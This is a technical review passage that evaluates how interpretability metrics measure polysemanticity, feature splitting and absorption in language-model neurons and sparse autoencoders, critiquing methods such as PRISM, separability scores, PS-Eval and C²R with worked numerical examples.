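*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* applies clustering to text. PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1%, ranked by the unit's average activation, then embeds them and sorts them into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each cluster based on the 20 passages in it that activate the unit most, with the most strongly activating tokens marked. Finally, PRISM embeds the five descriptions and averages their pairwise cosine similarities. A low average indicates polysemanticity.

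OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. PRISM always uses five clusters, so even a monosemantic unit gets five descriptions. The method relies on Gemini to describe all five clusters of such a unit in similar terms. Marking the tokens helps with this. If a unit fires on "the" in passages about five topics, the clusters may divide by topic, but the descriptions can still agree.

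To test the descriptions, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts for each one and compared the unit's activation on these with its activation on random texts. The AUC is the share of pairs, each containing one generated text and one random text, in which the generated text activates the unit more strongly. On 60 GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions for each neuron had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single description from OpenAI's 2023 method.

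This comparison favours PRISM, which had five attempts at each neuron. When the researchers randomly reassigned descriptions between neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average over all of PRISM's real descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's. Polysemanticity also requires more than one good description. If the best averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average 0.60, compared with 0.49 in the randomised test. This is some evidence that the other four describe additional concepts, but it is much weaker than the headline figure.

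The results for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, are harder to interpret. PRISM's descriptions of a single feature were more similar to one another than for any other units tested, which makes these features the most monosemantic by its measure. But the descriptions predicted activity poorly, with an AUC of 0.54 for the best description and 0.43 on average, while a competing method that gives each feature one description reached 0.58. Descriptions can be similar because the feature responds to one concept or because they are all vague.

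The researchers conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than SAE features, but the AUC figures for the two kinds of unit aren't directly comparable. The published AUC formula counts a tie as a failure. An SAE feature is often inactive on both texts, which produces a tie, whereas a neuron almost never has exactly the same activation on two texts. The chance-level AUC is therefore below 0.5 for SAE features.

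Dissimilar descriptions of a unit are also hard to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of the same neuron were often about as dissimilar as descriptions drawn at random from other neurons. Those neurons could be extremely polysemantic, but their descriptions had an average AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so many of the descriptions may be wrong.

In the human check, one co-author described the five clusters for each of six units, without seeing Gemini's descriptions, and rated how polysemantic each unit seemed. The researchers report a high correlation between these ratings and PRISM's scores but give no figure. With only six units, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.99. The co-author also saw only passages that PRISM had selected and sorted, so the check could not reveal a concept missing from the top 1% of activations.

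## Scores based on labelled concepts

If people have already labelled a collection of texts by concept, researchers can use the labels to measure which concepts a unit responds to. Suppose every article in a news collection has one of four labels: world, sports, business or science. Researchers can record the unit's activation on each article and count how many of the four topics activate it. They can also test how well the unit's activation predicts an article's label. Both calculations take little compute, and neither requires a written explanation of the unit or an embedding model.

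These scores miss concepts that have no labels. If the collection contains no Korean text, a unit that responds to both sports articles and Korean looks monosemantic, and a unit that responds only to Korean never fires. Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEBench suite includes several tests of this kind, acknowledge that labelled concepts cover only a fraction of an SAE's features.

### Counting the units that concepts share

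Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the neurons of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with the features of SAEs trained on those models. They used five datasets, with labels for four parts of speech, four news topics, six emotions, seven kinds of named entity and 14 kinds of encyclopaedia entry.

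For each concept, they list the 80 units with the highest average activation. The overlap is the number of units that appear on every list, divided by the number that appear on at least one. For example, if two concepts' lists share 20 units, the overlap is 20/140, or 14%.

For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among Gemma's neurons and 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 features. A wider SAE, with about 65,000 features, had less overlap on all five datasets. The order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the fixed number of 80 with a threshold. At the strictest threshold, the overlap for named entities was 24% for neurons, 4.5% for the narrower SAE and 0.6% for the wider one.

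These figures support the claim that SAE features are more specialised than neurons, but overlap is a poor measure of how many units are polysemantic. A unit that responds to sports and business but not to the other two topics isn't on every list, so it doesn't count as shared. A unit that responds to newspaper prose in general could be on all four lists and count as shared, although it may represent a single concept. The measure also becomes stricter as the number of concepts grows, which may be why Gemma's neurons had an overlap of only about 9% on the 14 kinds of encyclopaedia entry.

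### The distance between activation distributions

Fereidouni and colleagues see a different problem with overlap: it ignores how strongly a unit responds to each concept. Their separability score uses the whole distribution of activations. For each of $k$ concepts, they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of the unit's activation on inputs with that label. They average these into a mixture $M$ and compute the normalised Jensen–Shannon distance,

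$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a value is. The distance is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if no two of them overlap. A layer's score is the average over its units.

Suppose a unit fires on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles, always at the same strength. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The unit fires half the time in the mixture, which therefore has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is 0.53, and $\log_2 2$ is 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.53}$, or 0.73. If the unit fired on 70% of sports articles and 30% of business articles, the distance would be 0.34.

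The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-2B, with an average over the five datasets.

| Units | L0 | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopaedia | Named entities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 | 0.349 |
| SAE, 16k | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 | 0.487 |
| SAE, 16k | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 | 0.564 |
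| SAE, 65k | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 | 0.553 |
| SAE, 65k | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 | 0.611 |

Every SAE scored higher than the neurons on every dataset. The same was true of DeepSeek-R1, where the average rose from 0.36 to 0.67. At each width, the sparser SAE scored higher.

The effect of width is harder to isolate, because the two SAEs in the main comparison also differ in sparsity. The 16k SAE has an L0 of 116, and the 65k SAE has an L0 of 93. If the score changes in proportion to the logarithm of L0, as a rough fit to the table suggests, the difference in sparsity accounts for over a third of the gap between their scores. The wider but less sparse SAE, with an L0 of 197, beat the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 on only two of the five datasets.

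A unit can get a high score even if it responds to more than one concept. The difference of entropies in the formula is the mutual information between activation and label, or how much the activation reveals about the label when all labels are equally common. A unit that fires at strength 2 on every sports article and at strength 8 on every business article responds to two concepts, but its activation reveals the label completely, so it has a distance of 1. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, because its activations for the two concepts are easy to tell apart.

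The formula also penalises some good detectors. A neuron that perfectly picks out one of the 14 kinds of encyclopaedia entry and responds identically to the other 13 has a distance of only 0.31, below the average of 0.405 for Gemma's neurons on that dataset. To reach 1, a neuron would need a separate range of activation for each of the 14 kinds.

Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this result for some units by assigning a distance of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. This rule is sensible for a feature that fires on thousands of sports articles and nothing else. But a feature that fires on a single article also gets a 1. So does a feature that fires on only two random articles if both have the same label, and the chance of that is 25% with four equally common topics. The rule doesn't apply to Gemma's neurons, because they are active on every input.

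Wider and sparser SAEs probably benefit most. The average feature fires on about 1.7% of inputs in the table's first SAE and 0.14% in its last (L0 divided by width). Some of the improvement from neurons to SAEs, and from one SAE to the next, could therefore come from features that fire too rarely to show a second concept. Fereidouni and colleagues don't report how many features got a 1 under the rule. They also used the distributions to suppress concepts in the model, which tests the units' effects.

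### Whether one unit is enough

Other scores start from a concept and measure how much of the information about it is in one unit. In k-sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues find the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a linear classifier on only those $k$ features and measure its accuracy on labelled texts. If one feature predicts the label nearly as well as five do, the concept is concentrated in that feature. A large gain from adding a second feature can indicate feature splitting.

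On Gemma-2-2B, individual neurons scored 0.65 on this test, and every SAE that Karvonen and colleagues trained did significantly better. However, the test barely distinguished one SAE from another, and the scores were noisy. The best results with a single feature came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, which is denser than most researchers choose. The separability score, in contrast, was better for the sparser SAEs.

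Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, also check whether other features could do the same job. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score uses decision trees, which classify a text through a series of yes-or-no questions about feature activations. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the best single feature, $a_1$ the accuracy of the best remaining feature after they remove it, and $b_i$ the accuracy of a tree with $i$ levels of questions. The score for one concept is

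$$a_0\times\tfrac12\Big[\,\underbrace{2(a_0-a_1)}_{\text{local}}+\underbrace{1-\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_0)}_{\text{global}}\Big].$$

The local term is high if no other feature can replace the best one, and the global term is high if adding other features to the best one hardly improves accuracy. For a public SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the best feature had an accuracy of 0.75, the local term was 0.10 and the global term was 0.79. The score is the accuracy times the mean of the two terms, or 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79)/2 ≈ 0.33.

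That is lower than it sounds, because even a dictionary with no information about the concept scores 0.25. Every feature and every tree in it has an accuracy of 0.5, which makes the local term 0 and the global term 1. An ordinary SAE that Härle and colleagues trained averaged 0.27 over toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. Its best features were informative, with an average accuracy of 0.70, but removing one barely lowered the accuracy because another feature was almost as good. This SAE also had 2,048 features active on each token, ten times the upper end of the usual range, so its score may not be typical.

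Härle and colleagues then trained an SAE with the concept labels, reserving one feature for each concept. Its average score was 0.52, and the ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of the label-trained SAE's best feature. This shows that the score responds when a concept is concentrated in one feature, although an SAE trained on the labels should do well on a test of those labels.

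The score improved least for toxicity, from 0.26 to 0.37. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity may be too broad for one feature and that narrower concepts, such as hate speech or profanity, might score better. This is another example of the granularity problem. Duplicate features also lower the score. If two identical features both detect a concept perfectly, the local term is 0 and the score is 0.5, even though both features are monosemantic.

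A high score on either test doesn't show that the feature responds only to the labelled concept. Suppose a feature fires on all Arabic texts and all lists of car prices, and that each makes up 1% of ordinary text. A balanced test might contain 100 Arabic texts and 100 random others, of which about one is a price list. The feature classifies 199 of the 200 correctly, for an accuracy of 99.5%. But in ordinary text, half of the texts that activate it are price lists. Price lists barely affect the score because the balanced test makes Arabic texts a hundred times as common as they are. Both methods can show that a concept is concentrated in a feature, but researchers would have to examine everything else that activates the feature to show that it responds only to that concept.

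### When two meanings share a word

Ambiguous words seem to offer an easier test, because dictionaries already list their meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test made of 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and the space between someone's teeth. The researchers run the sentences through GPT-2 small and record which SAE feature fires most strongly on the word. The SAE succeeds on a pair if the top feature is the same in both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, or different when the meaning is different.

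Accuracy rose with width but levelled off at around 49,000 features. ReLU SAEs balanced precision and recall better than JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, although researchers had developed those two to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs that get different top features, increased from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers. This may be more because the language model works out the meaning from context than because the SAEs differ. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations reaches the maximum specificity, because its top feature almost always differs within a pair, so they recommend using specificity only alongside the other measures.

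PS-Eval has two other limitations. By default, the researchers trained their SAEs on text from the dataset the test is based on, so the results may not carry over to SAEs trained on general text. The test also compares only uses of the same word, so a feature that responds to both outer space and river banks would pass if different features fired most strongly on the other meanings of "space" and "bank".

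Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, question whether a unit that fires on both meanings of a word is evidence of superposition, since it may simply respond to the word. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had marked the meaning of each word. They then compared neuron activations in nine language models on pairs of sentences that had the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings.

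In all nine models, activations were more similar for one word with two meanings than for two words with one meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference with a ratio,

$$R=\frac{\text{same word, different meaning}-\text{different word, same meaning}}{\text{same word, same meaning}-\text{different word, different meaning}},$$

where each phrase stands for an average similarity. If sharing a word adds $L$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $S$, the ratio is $(L-S)/(L+S)$. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which implies that the word accounts for 87% of the combined effect at the start and about 65% at the end. The addition is a simplification, but Ait Hou and Hwa found little interaction between the two effects.

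They also report that 18 to 36% of the SAE features active on an ambiguous word blend its meanings. A feature counts as blending if it fires for both meanings and its average activations for them differ by less than half a standard deviation. Quadrupling the width of the GPT-2 SAEs from 32,000 features made little difference.

A feature can meet this definition without responding to the word itself. For example, a feature for singular nouns would also fire equally on both meanings of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a feature that responds equally to the different meanings of each of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but it fires on too many words to identify any one of them and more likely responds to something general.

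Correcting for word form also seems to have a modest effect on counts of polysemantic neurons so far. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied this correction to a standard polysemanticity score, 6.5% of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged in the sixth layer no longer counted as polysemantic. The average across layers was 10.4%. They consider this a conservative lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 clearest detectors of each word.

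The two studies imply different meanings of "unrelated". In PS-Eval, two uses of a word are unrelated if their meanings differ, so a feature that fires most strongly on both doesn't separate them. Ait Hou and Hwa count the shared word as a relation, so the same feature can be monosemantic for a word form. They still want SAEs to separate meanings, because a feature that responds to the word regardless of its meaning can't be used to change one meaning without the other. But a language model must also represent the word itself, if only to spell or rhyme it, so a feature for the word can belong in an SAE's dictionary.

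Suppose an SAE has three features that fire on "space": one for the word, one for outer space and one for gaps. The SAE represents both meanings separately, but if the word feature is the strongest, PS-Eval records a failure every time the meaning changes. Ait Hou and Hwa's measure gives a rate of 33%, near the top of their reported range, because one of the three active features blends meanings. They advise checking whether the examples that activate a feature most strongly share a word and, if they do, testing whether the feature distinguishes the word's meanings. A feature that doesn't distinguish them may still be monosemantic, but its description should be, for example, "the word *bank*" rather than "banking".

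## Controlled experiments on feature splitting and absorption

An SAE's mistakes are easier to see on a concept with an exact definition. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. After a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", Gemma-2-2B can usually name the first letter of new words.

The researchers recorded the model's activation vector on each word and trained 26 linear classifiers, or probes, one per letter. Each probe uses the whole vector, unlike a k-sparse probe. The probe for S gives a direction along which the model represents "starts with S", and it shows how well a detector can do with the information available. For each letter, they then found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

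They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. No SAE's letter features matched the probes' F1. The letter features had high precision but low recall in sparse SAEs, and low precision but high recall in dense ones. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 differed from letter to letter. Splitting and absorption both help explain the low recall.

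### One letter, two features

In one example of feature splitting, two features align with the probe for the letter L in a layer 0 SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105. One fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", such as "la" and "li", and the other on tokens that begin with a capital "L", such as "LIFT" and "Louise". Both features are monosemantic, but neither detects the letter well by itself.

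Chanin and colleagues detect splits by adding features to a k-sparse probe one at a time. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the new feature as part of a split. For the letter L, F1 rose by about 0.08 when the probe went from one feature to two, and by less than 0.01 at each later step. For N, no step added as much as 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well, and later studies have kept 0.03.

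The threshold determines the smallest split the test can detect. If a feature never fires falsely and has recall $R$, its F1 is $2R/(1+R)$, so adding a second feature that catches everything the first one misses raises F1 by $(1-R)/(1+R)$. For this gain to exceed the threshold of 0.03, the second feature must cover about 6% of the tokens that start with L. A feature for capital L easily covers that many, but a feature for a single word does not, so the test does not detect it.

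Splitting was more frequent in sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it a problem in itself, because the pieces are easy to find and some users will prefer two specific features to one general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), however, raises the concern that if a feature for punctuation splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary may have no feature left for punctuation in general, which may be the category the language model uses.

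### Why a general feature goes silent

In absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs that contain its concept. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose underlying concepts they knew. They gave four concepts directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One concept, later used as the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and the other three in 5% each. Each input was the sum of the directions of the concepts present, all at strength 1. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features learned one concept per feature, with no errors.

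They then changed one thing. One of the rarer concepts, the child, still occurred in 5% of inputs, but only when the parent was present, just as the word "short" never occurs without a first letter S. The two unrelated concepts still got perfect features. The other two features changed:

| Feature | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | the parent is present without the child | parent |
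| Child's | the child is present | parent + child |

The sparsity penalty explains the change. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and child, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with these encoder and decoder directions and no biases:

$$w_p = p-\delta c,\qquad w_c = c,\qquad d_p = p,\qquad d_c = c+\delta p .$$

If only the parent is present, the parent's feature fires at strength 1 and reconstructs the input exactly. If both are present, the parent's feature fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's at 1, and the reconstruction is

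$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c+\delta p) = p+c .$$

This reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so absorption adds no reconstruction error. It also reduces the sum of the two activations from 2 to $2-\delta$ when parent and child occur together. In the artificial data, the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, so full absorption lowers the average penalised activity for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25. L0 falls by the same amount, but only when $\delta$ reaches 1, because the parent's feature is then inactive on inputs that contain the child.

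The proof allows the child's decoder direction to be longer than 1, which most SAE designs forbid. If its length is fixed at 1, the child's feature has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the sum of activations when both concepts are present is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so absorption still lowers it, but by 0.59 instead of 1. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for directions of fixed length. Both proofs compare only solutions that differ in how much they absorb, so they don't rule out a better solution of another kind. In the experiment, training did end up at absorption.

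Absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, the child's feature supplied a fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent's feature made up the difference. The parent's feature fired at 0.22 when the parent had strength 1.00 and at 0.12 when it had strength 0.90. At strength 0.75, the parent's feature did not fire, because the child's feature already supplied more than that.

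Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 in the child's presence and at 1.00 otherwise. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activations but limits the number of active features. Representing both concepts with one feature leaves room for another within that limit.

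Some authors use the word differently. For Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, absorption means that a parent and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, $k$ active children and a residual of size $\alpha$ for each, they find that the shared direction is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

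Using $k$ active features gives a loss of $k\lambda$, while using one active feature that leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ per child gives a loss of $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. Collapsing to one feature worsens reconstruction, so a low enough penalty $\lambda$ prevents it, but in the version that Chanin and colleagues describe, absorption is favourable at any penalty above zero.

### The missing word "short"

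The same pattern appears in real SAEs. In a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, one feature looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, another feature fires that responds only to variants of that word, such as "SHORT".

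The decoder direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the S feature does on other words, so it adds about the same amount of the S direction to the model's activations.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured the change in

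$$m = g_{y} - \tfrac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} g_l ,$$

where $g_y$ is the model's score for the correct letter as the next token and the sum covers the other 25 letters. They kept the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors could not affect the result. Removing the "short" feature lowered $m$ by more than 6. No other feature had an effect anywhere near as large.

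This result could also mean that, without the "short" feature, the model can't identify the word and so can't spell it. To check, the researchers removed the component along the S probe from the feature's decoder direction and repeated the test. Setting the feature to zero now deleted all of its output except that component, and no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the small S component, not on the rest of the feature's output.

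Gaps like this matter to anyone who uses a feature to monitor or change a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on one for a different letter. This worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. They didn't trace each failure to its cause, but absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the S feature does nothing to a word whose S is represented by another feature. They are more concerned about features that seem to track bias or deception, where an unnoticed exception could be serious.

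### Counting absorbed cases

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues start with the main features for a letter, including any that the 0.03 test identifies as a split. They collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is silent, and take a random 200 if there are more. For each token, they estimate the effect of removing every active feature. They count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1. The absorption rate is then

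$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

For example, a probe might recognise 1,000 tokens that start with S. If the main features miss 150 of them, and 60 of those have a single dominant replacement, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 misses might be absorption shared among several features or have another cause. The measure also excludes partial absorption, in which a main feature still fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues consider the rate a conservative estimate.

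"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and SAEs trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It varied widely between the first letters tested but showed no clear trend from layer to layer.

The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it answers. Removing a feature at the word's position then has little effect, whether or not that feature has absorbed anything.

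Karvonen and colleagues removed this limit in SAEBench by measuring what each feature writes instead of what happens when it is gone. They take a token that the probe classifies correctly and calculate how far its activation vector extends along the probe direction $\mathbf{p}$. Feature $i$, with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, contributes $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}$ to this. If the main features together contribute at least the full amount, the token scores 0. Otherwise its score is

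$$\frac{\text{contribution of the absorbing features}}{\text{contribution of the absorbing features}+\text{contribution of the main features}} ,$$

where the absorbing features are the other active features with positive contributions. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench displays 1 minus this average so that higher is better.

Suppose that, for one token, the main S feature contributes 6 units along the S direction and other features contribute 3. The token scores 3/9, or 33%. If the main feature is inactive and a word feature contributes 9 units, the token scores 100%. The score therefore captures partial and shared absorption, which the original measure misses.

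But the method can also count ordinary overlap as absorption. It can set a minimum similarity to the probe and a maximum number of absorbing features, but the published settings switch both off. Sixty unrelated features that each contribute 0.05 therefore count as much as one word feature that contributes 3, and negative contributions don't cancel them out. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. This flaw can't explain that trend, because it should inflate the scores of dense SAEs, which have more features active at once. They also found that absorption increased with width in almost every design, which agrees with the earlier results.

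More training doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The absorption score averaged 0.19 after 500 million tokens of training and was 0.21 after a billion. One would expect this if absorption comes from the training objective.

Both measures use only first letters, an unusual kind of hierarchy in which each letter has hundreds or thousands of words below it. They also rely on the language model representing spelling well. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and suspect this is because it represents such concepts less well. Scores can also differ greatly between models of similar size. Jin and colleagues tested BatchTopK SAEs on layer 20 of two 8-billion-parameter models, and the SAEs scored 0.15 on Llama 3 and 0.007 on Qwen3.

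*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It also reports a stricter measure, full absorption, which requires every main feature to be inactive and one other feature to account for at least 40% of the projection onto the probe.

### Why the usual scores miss it

Absorption is hard to notice in a feature's top activating examples. The S feature's top examples all start with S, and the "short" feature's are all forms of "short", so both look monosemantic. The problem shows up in texts where the S feature should have fired but didn't, and a list of activating examples excludes those by definition.

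Scores based on written explanations usually miss absorption. For example, a feature might fire on every female name except "Lily", which has its own feature. In SAEBench's 14-text test, the four activating texts contain other female names, so a judge given the explanation "female names" labels them all correctly. The judge will make a mistake only if one of the 10 random texts contains "Lily" and no other female name. If one text in 5,000 does, the chance of a mistake is 0.2%. The "Lily" feature also gets full marks.

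Mencattini and colleagues' measure $P$, which compares decoder directions with the true concepts, rises under absorption, but only because of the child's feature. In the artificial data, the parent's feature writes only the parent concept, so it contributes 0 to $P$ even though it fails to fire on some inputs that contain that concept. Under full absorption, the child's feature writes both concepts equally, so it contributes 0.5, the same as a feature that mixes two unrelated concepts.

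Whether the child's feature counts as polysemantic is debatable. It fires on one concept, and everything it writes is true of that concept, since "short" starts with S. It would not be polysemantic under a definition that requires unrelated concepts. It is still poorly suited to changing one thing at a time, because switching it off removes both the word and its first letter.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between encoder and decoder could reveal absorption without labels. In the fully absorbed case, the cosine similarity is 0.71 between the two decoder directions and −0.71 between the encoder directions, so the features have similar outputs but tend not to fire together. They caution that the mismatch may have other causes. Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives show a similar pattern, although neither concept is a special case of the other.

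### Remedies and what they cost

Since the sparsity objective rewards absorption, most remedies add something to the training that makes it expensive.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary into nested groups, the largest of which is the full dictionary, and sum the reconstruction errors each group makes by itself. On artificial hierarchical data, an ordinary SAE absorbed the parent feature into its child features, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same width did not.

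The earlier parent-and-child example shows why. Suppose the smallest group contains only the parent's feature. When both concepts are present, this group has a squared error of 1 if the feature fires and 2 if it is silent. Full absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on each such input and reduces the sparsity penalty by at most its weight, $\lambda$. For Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, $\lambda$ was 0.00003.

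The nested losses also have the side effect of making hedging more likely, because a small group is a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries are prone to hedging. In this example, if the sparsity penalty is ignored, total error is lowest when the parent's feature has a component of about 0.11 along the child's direction.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven designs they compared, and that it increased only slightly with width. But at the same sparsity, their reconstructions were worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The table shows the size of both effects in Jin and colleagues' results, averaged over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 95% confidence intervals. All the SAEs have 65,536 features and an L0 of 100. The reconstruction score is 1 if replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the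 model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it harms the predictions as much as setting the activations to zero.

| Design | Absorption | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 |

The Matryoshka SAEs had less than a fifth of the absorption of the BatchTopK SAEs, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. They fell 4.0% short of a perfect reconstruction score, compared with 3.8% for the BatchTopK SAEs. In a single comparison on layer 20, the Matryoshka SAE had a slightly higher reconstruction score.

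The last two designs in the table discourage features from writing similar things. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions. C²R, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, finds for each feature $i$ the feature $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert z_i\rVert + \lVert z_j\rVert\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or 0 if it is negative) and $\lVert z_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of feature $i$'s squared activations over a batch of inputs.

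The sum in brackets is meant to favour keeping a concept in one feature. For example, a batch might contain the parent alone four times and the parent with the child once. Without absorption, the parent's feature fires at strength 1 on all five inputs and the child's on one, so the sum is $\sqrt5+1$, or 3.24. With full absorption and decoder directions of length 1, the parent's feature fires on four inputs and the child's fires once at $\sqrt2$, so the sum is 3.41. The usual sparsity penalty instead favours absorption, since the activations total 6 without it and 5.41 with it.

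The sum alone would not eliminate absorption, because its lowest value here, 3.16, is at an absorption of one third. Jin and colleagues' guarantee has a condition for this reason, and 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked satisfied it. The whole penalty is lowest with no absorption, because the factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ is zero when the parent's and child's directions are at right angles. This suggests much of the benefit comes from discouraging similar directions, which OrtSAE also does. The absorption scores also suggest this, since the confidence intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap.

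In the table, C²R's absorption score is almost twice as high as Matryoshka's, although Jin and colleagues write that C²R consistently has the best score. Their narrower claim, that C²R has the least absorption among methods that preserve reconstruction, fits these results better. Doubling the weight of the penalty lowered C²R's absorption to 0.043, still above Matryoshka's average, and lowered its reconstruction score to 0.952, well below Matryoshka's. C²R therefore seems preferable if any loss of reconstruction is unacceptable, and Matryoshka if reducing absorption is the priority. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions happen to be similar.

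None of these methods had a clear effect on splitting. BatchTopK averaged 1.10 features per letter and C²R averaged 1.04, a difference of one or two features over the whole alphabet, and the confidence intervals overlap.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning features to parents and allowing a child's feature to fire only if its parent's feature is also active. This rules out the "short" case, in which the S feature was silent. The parent's feature could still fire very weakly while the child's contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, but Tree SAEs also use nested reconstruction losses, which discourage this.

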